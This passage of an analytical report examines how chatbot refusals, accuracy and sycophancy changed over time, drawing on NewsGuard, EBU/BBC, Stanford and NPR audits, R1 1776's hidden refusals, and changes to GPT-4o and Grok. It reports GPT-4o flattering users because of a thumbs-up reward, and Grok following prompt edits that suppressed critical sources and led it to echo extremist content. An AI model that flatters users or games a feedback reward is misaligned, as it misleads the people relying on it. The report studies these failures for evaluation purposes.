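R1 1776's answers were not necessarily more accurate than those the original R1 could produce. The researchers also got R1 to answer most of the prompts, then had two OpenAI models choose the more factual answer from each pair. GPT-4.1 chose the original R1's answer 58% of the time, and o3 did so 62.5% of the time. In one case, GPT-4.1 judged that R1 1776 had wrongly described the activist Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. The percentages measure preferences between two answers, not accuracy, and the judges could have made mistakes on obscure subjects. Still, they suggest that retraining a model to answer can restore replies without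 making full use of the model's knowledge.

Naseh and colleagues also report that R1 1776 kept R1's performance on general benchmarks, but they give no figures, so the effect of the retraining on general accuracy remains unclear.

Retraining may also leave the old behaviour in place. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. The model refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics when they stored its parameters in 8 bits each, a common way to reduce running costs, but none of the ten at full precision. Compression can't add a political policy that the model never learned, so the retraining had probably hidden the refusals without removing them. Perplexity had evaluated the full-precision version but used the compressed one in its programming interface, where the refusals continued until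 the company fixed the problem in April 2025.

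## Repeated audits and documented changes in commercial assistants

A commercial assistant's answers can change overnight when its developer replaces the model, edits the system prompt or connects it to a search engine. Auditors who repeat their tests over time can record how refusals and errors change, but they seldom learn why. In a few cases, the developer has published the reason.

### Fewer refusals and more falsehoods

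Since July 2024, NewsGuard has regularly tested the leading chatbots on false claims circulating in the news. In the method described in its *Monthly AI False Claims Monitor*, each chatbot gets 30 prompts, three for each of ten claims. The first is a neutral question about the claim, the second is a request for details that treats the claim as true, and the third is written as if by someone trying to produce misinformation. Analysts record whether the chatbot repeats the claim, debunks it or gives no real response.

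According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), non-responses disappeared between August 2024 and August 2025, while the rate of repeated falsehoods nearly doubled. The last three rows below are calculated from the first two, with a debunk counted as a correct answer.

| Measure | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| False claim repeated | 18% | 35% |
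| No response | 31% | 0% |
| Claim debunked | 51% | 65% |
| Precision when answering | 74% | 65% |
| Truthfulness score | +33 | +30 |

Correct answers rose by 14 points and false ones by 17. The cautious chatbots of 2024 are therefore better if the harm from a false answer is more than about 0.8 times the benefit of a correct one. Only the rate of false answers doubled, although NewsGuard (2025) says in the subtitle of its press release that the average fail rate did. The company's broader fail rate, which also counts non-responses, fell from 49% to 35%.

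The doubling is less certain than the end of the non-responses, because NewsGuard picks new claims for each edition and some are harder than others. *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) reports the results for June 2025, and NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports those for July.

| Edition | False claim repeated | No response | Claim debunked |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
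| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The rate of false answers rose by 15 points from July to August 2025, almost as much as over the whole year. If NewsGuard had published its anniversary comparison a month earlier, it would have reported a rise of two points. The June and July editions also covered eleven chatbots instead of ten, but one extra chatbot can't explain a fall in non-responses from 31% to zero.

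One of the June claims was that flight-tracking data proved China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. NewsGuard asked about it six days after it first appeared, when established newspapers had already repeated it, and six of the eleven chatbots presented it as fact. Claims like this make a month difficult because chatbots that search the web at such a time mostly find the false claim repeated.

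Malign prompts make up a third of the test, so the 35% figure does not measure an ordinary reader's risk. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends including them because propagandists do use chatbots this way. That is a good reason to test such prompts, but the broader fail rate counts a flat refusal to help a propagandist as a failure, when many developers would call it a success.

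Euronews (2025) lists each chatbot's rate of false answers for August 2025, ranging from 10% for Claude and 17% for Gemini to 57% for Inflection's Pi. Each rate is based on 30 replies, so these three chatbots gave 3, 5 and 17 false answers. The difference between Claude and Gemini could easily be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why Pi's rate was so much higher than theirs.

NewsGuard's explanation, that chatbots stopped declining to answer once they could search the web, does not account for Perplexity's results. The Decoder notes that Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024, so it declined none of them, and it had been a search product from the start. Yet a year later it repeated nearly half of the claims. Harder claims, worse search results or a change of model could each explain this.

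### The monitor in 2026

By January 2026 the rate of false answers was back near its June 2025 level. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a January rate of just over 28% for eleven chatbots.

A special edition that summer again used all three kinds of prompt, but its main results cover only the neutral and leading ones. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested eleven chatbots on ten false claims favourable to China. The chatbots repeated the claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. One question put to the assistant from the French company Mistral was whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. It found no credible evidence of one when asked in English, but in Mandarin it answered yes and cited Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency.

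Mistral told NewsGuard that it removes disinformation sources from its training data and blocks untrustworthy sites from its assistant's searches. Its assistant still repeated 38% of the claims across both languages, close to the worst result, DeepSeek's 40%. Nobody tested the assistant without the filters, so they may have prevented some errors, but they evidently let a lot through. The audit's product list includes ChatGPT-5.5 alongside Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0, which were long out of date by July 2026, so either the auditors used old versions of those two or the list is wrong.

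Refusals were again a factor in an August 2026 audit. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. They attribute the gap mainly to Chinese chatbots declining to answer. The 53% is therefore not a rate of false statements and is not comparable with the 35% from August 2025.

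*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), by the American broadcaster NPR, reports a joint test with NewsGuard that included a comparison with ordinary web search, which the monitor lacks. The two organisations wrote a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran, and put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access in July 2026. A reply counted as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the beginning, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. About three quarters of the replies met this standard.

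The scoring is strict about warnings that appear late in a reply. Asked whether thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI presented the story as a report by the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Meta AI said only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation, and NPR did not count this as a debunk. Google objects that many of the "failed" replies gave useful context and links, and that few people ask such questions.

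NPR then checked the first page of results from four search engines. It found that the only relevant links repeated the falsehood more often than a chatbot left it entirely unchallenged. This matters when judging refusals, because a user whom a chatbot turns away will probably try a search engine next and may still end up with the false story.

### Ordinary questions about the news

While NewsGuard chooses questions that are likely to produce errors, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, chose questions that their audiences had asked, such as "Who is the Pope?" For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 organisations rated 2,709 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to a shared set of 30 questions. They found a significant accuracy problem (one that could materially mislead a reader) in 20% of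 the answers. Many of these answers were out of date. Several assistants still named Francis as Pope weeks after his death, and Copilot did so in a reply that also gave the date of his death.

Only the BBC had run the test before, so only its own answers allow a comparison over time.

| BBC answers only | December 2024 | May–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers rated | 362 | 237 |
| Refusals | 13 | 1 |
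| Significant problem of any kind | 51% | 37% |
| Significant accuracy problem | 31% | 25% |
| Significant accuracy problem, Gemini | 46% | 25% |

Refusals and errors both fell between the first and second rounds. Gemini gave 12 of the 13 refusals in the first round and none in the second, and its accuracy improved the most of any assistant. The EBU report cites NewsGuard for the view that inaccuracy rises when assistants try to answer everything, but the BBC's figures, a few pages earlier in the report, don't fit that view.

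They don't prove the opposite either. With samples of this size, the overall fall in accuracy problems from 31% to 25% could be chance, although the fall for Gemini probably isn't. The BBC had used paid or business versions of some assistants in the first round and used free versions of all four in the second. It also had to choose the second set of questions further in advance, so they covered fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants handle worst. There were also only 13 refusals among some 375 replies. Had the assistants answered those 13 questions, all wrongly, the share of answers with accuracy problems would have risen by only about two points.

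The study's best-known result concerns Gemini as well. A press release from the EBU (2025) says that Gemini performed worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. Nearly all of the excess came from sourcing, for example missing links or links to pages that did not support the claim. On the plain question of whether the answer was factually accurate, the counts in the report's appendix put Gemini first:

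| Assistant | Significant factual problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 14% | 72% |
| Perplexity | 16% | 15% |
| Copilot | 18% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 20% | 24% |

With misquotations included, the rates for all four assistants are between 18% and 22%. Neither this study nor NewsGuard's supports the claim that Gemini produced the most false statements, though a newspaper reader who saw only the headline figure would have concluded that it did.

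### Search arrived at the same time

Neither series can isolate the effect of refusing less. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points out that between NewsGuard's audits, developers both had their chatbots decline fewer prompts and gave them access to the web. Web access can supply correct answers that a model never learned, but it can also expose the model to new falsehoods.

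A later audit suggests that search failures account for a large share of chatbots' errors on current news. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes a test in which researchers asked each of six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC reports. The chatbots gave 1,497 wrong answers out of 12,600. In 39% of the wrong answers, the chatbot had found nothing relevant enough, and in another 33% it had relied on a different source on the same subject. For instance, a BBC article in Hindi gave India's share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, but one chatbot found an English industry site with a figure of 10–12% and answered 10%. When a chatbot found the right article, it almost always answered correctly.

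This audit may overstate the problem for some products. The BBC tries to stop AI companies from collecting its articles, and a chatbot whose developer respects this can't easily find them. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC, while Grok 4 cited it in 28.5% of its replies. In the EBU study, by contrast, broadcasters that normally block AI companies lifted their blocks during the test, so those results may be better than users ordinarily get.

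Separating the two causes would require testing one model on the same claims on the same day, with search on or off and with permission to decline given or withheld. Kalai and colleagues did the second half of this when they told GPT-5-mini to guess. None of these audits did this for news questions with search.

### Are the most accurate models the most reliable?

On a multiple-choice test without an "I don't know" option, the most accurate model makes the fewest errors, because every answer is either right or wrong. The ranking can change when the questions contain mistakes. The Stanford HAI researchers inserted one false detail into questions about American and Canadian news. Four leading models had scored between 88% and 96% on the original questions. On the altered ones, Grok 4 scored 70%, while GPT-5 fell to 19%.

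Noticing the false detail and answering correctly were separate abilities. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but got only 55% of the questions right. Grok 4 flagged 59% and got 70% right, often because its search found the correct facts anyway. Training a model only to spot false premises could therefore still leave many of its final answers wrong.

Tests that allow abstention show that the most accurate model can be one that rarely abstains. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it had the highest accuracy of any model on AA-Omniscience, about 54%. But it gave a false answer to about 88% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, which is about 40% of all questions. Wei and colleagues' results for o3, compared with GPT-5, show the same pattern on a smaller scale.

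### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

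A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the total reward is r = r₁ + w·r₂, where r₁ is the main signal and r₂ comes from the buttons. If r₁ is 0.1 higher for a frank answer than for a flattering one, and r₂ is 0.2 higher for the flattering one, the flattering answer gets a higher total reward once w exceeds 0.5, even if the main signal stays the same. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights.

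OpenAI's standard tests of the update gave good results, and users who tried it in a small comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its launch checks, and it released the update on the basis of the favourable results, which it later called the wrong decision. The user comparison was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy, because a model that has learned to please people will tend to do well when users are asked whether they like it.

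OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, add tests for sycophancy, let some users try updates early and announce even small changes.

Outsiders measured little in those three days. Users posted striking conversations, which prove that the behaviour occurred but not how often. OpenAI's account gives no figures for factual accuracy before and after the update, and it doesn't separate the effect of the buttons from that of the other changes. It is reasonable to infer from the experiments on warmth and approval that the update produced more false answers, but nobody has shown this directly.

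### Grok's changing instructions

Changes to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, are easier to trace because many were edits to a system prompt. In February 2025, users found an instruction in the prompt to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed it, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, said an employee had added it without asking for approval. Of all the edits, this one most clearly bears on accuracy because it excluded sources based on what they concluded.

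On May 14, Grok's account on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and started publishing its prompts. These showed that in early July the company told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days the account praised Hitler. xAI deleted that instruction, but when it later apologised, it blamed other instructions that were not in the published main prompt. It said these were in code separate from the model, had been live for 16 hours and had led Grok to echo extremist posts.

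For *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025), the *New York Times* tested successive versions of Grok on 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. By July 11, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, while the answers to about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left. In one case, Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised a fix, and the next day's version named low birth rates.

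The *Times* measured political leaning, and many of its questions have no correct answer. Its results are good evidence that a developer can shift a chatbot's opinions within days, though not always in the intended direction. They don't show how many factual errors any prompt added or removed.

### Taking the answer away

A smaller change in 2026 followed directly from the audit by NPR and NewsGuard. Microsoft's search engine Bing showed an AI summary for fewer than half of the questions, and most of those summaries failed to debunk the false story. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions Bing had failed, Bing no longer produced a summary for them.

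Microsoft told NPR that its AI answers draw on search results and that it encourages users to check the sources. NPR observed that the summaries no longer appeared. It is a fairly safe inference that Microsoft had switched them off for those questions because of the test. The change lowers the error rate on those questions without raising accuracy. Google said it had updated some of the answers that NPR criticised. If NPR repeated the same 30 questions, both companies would probably score better, even if their products did no better on new false stories.
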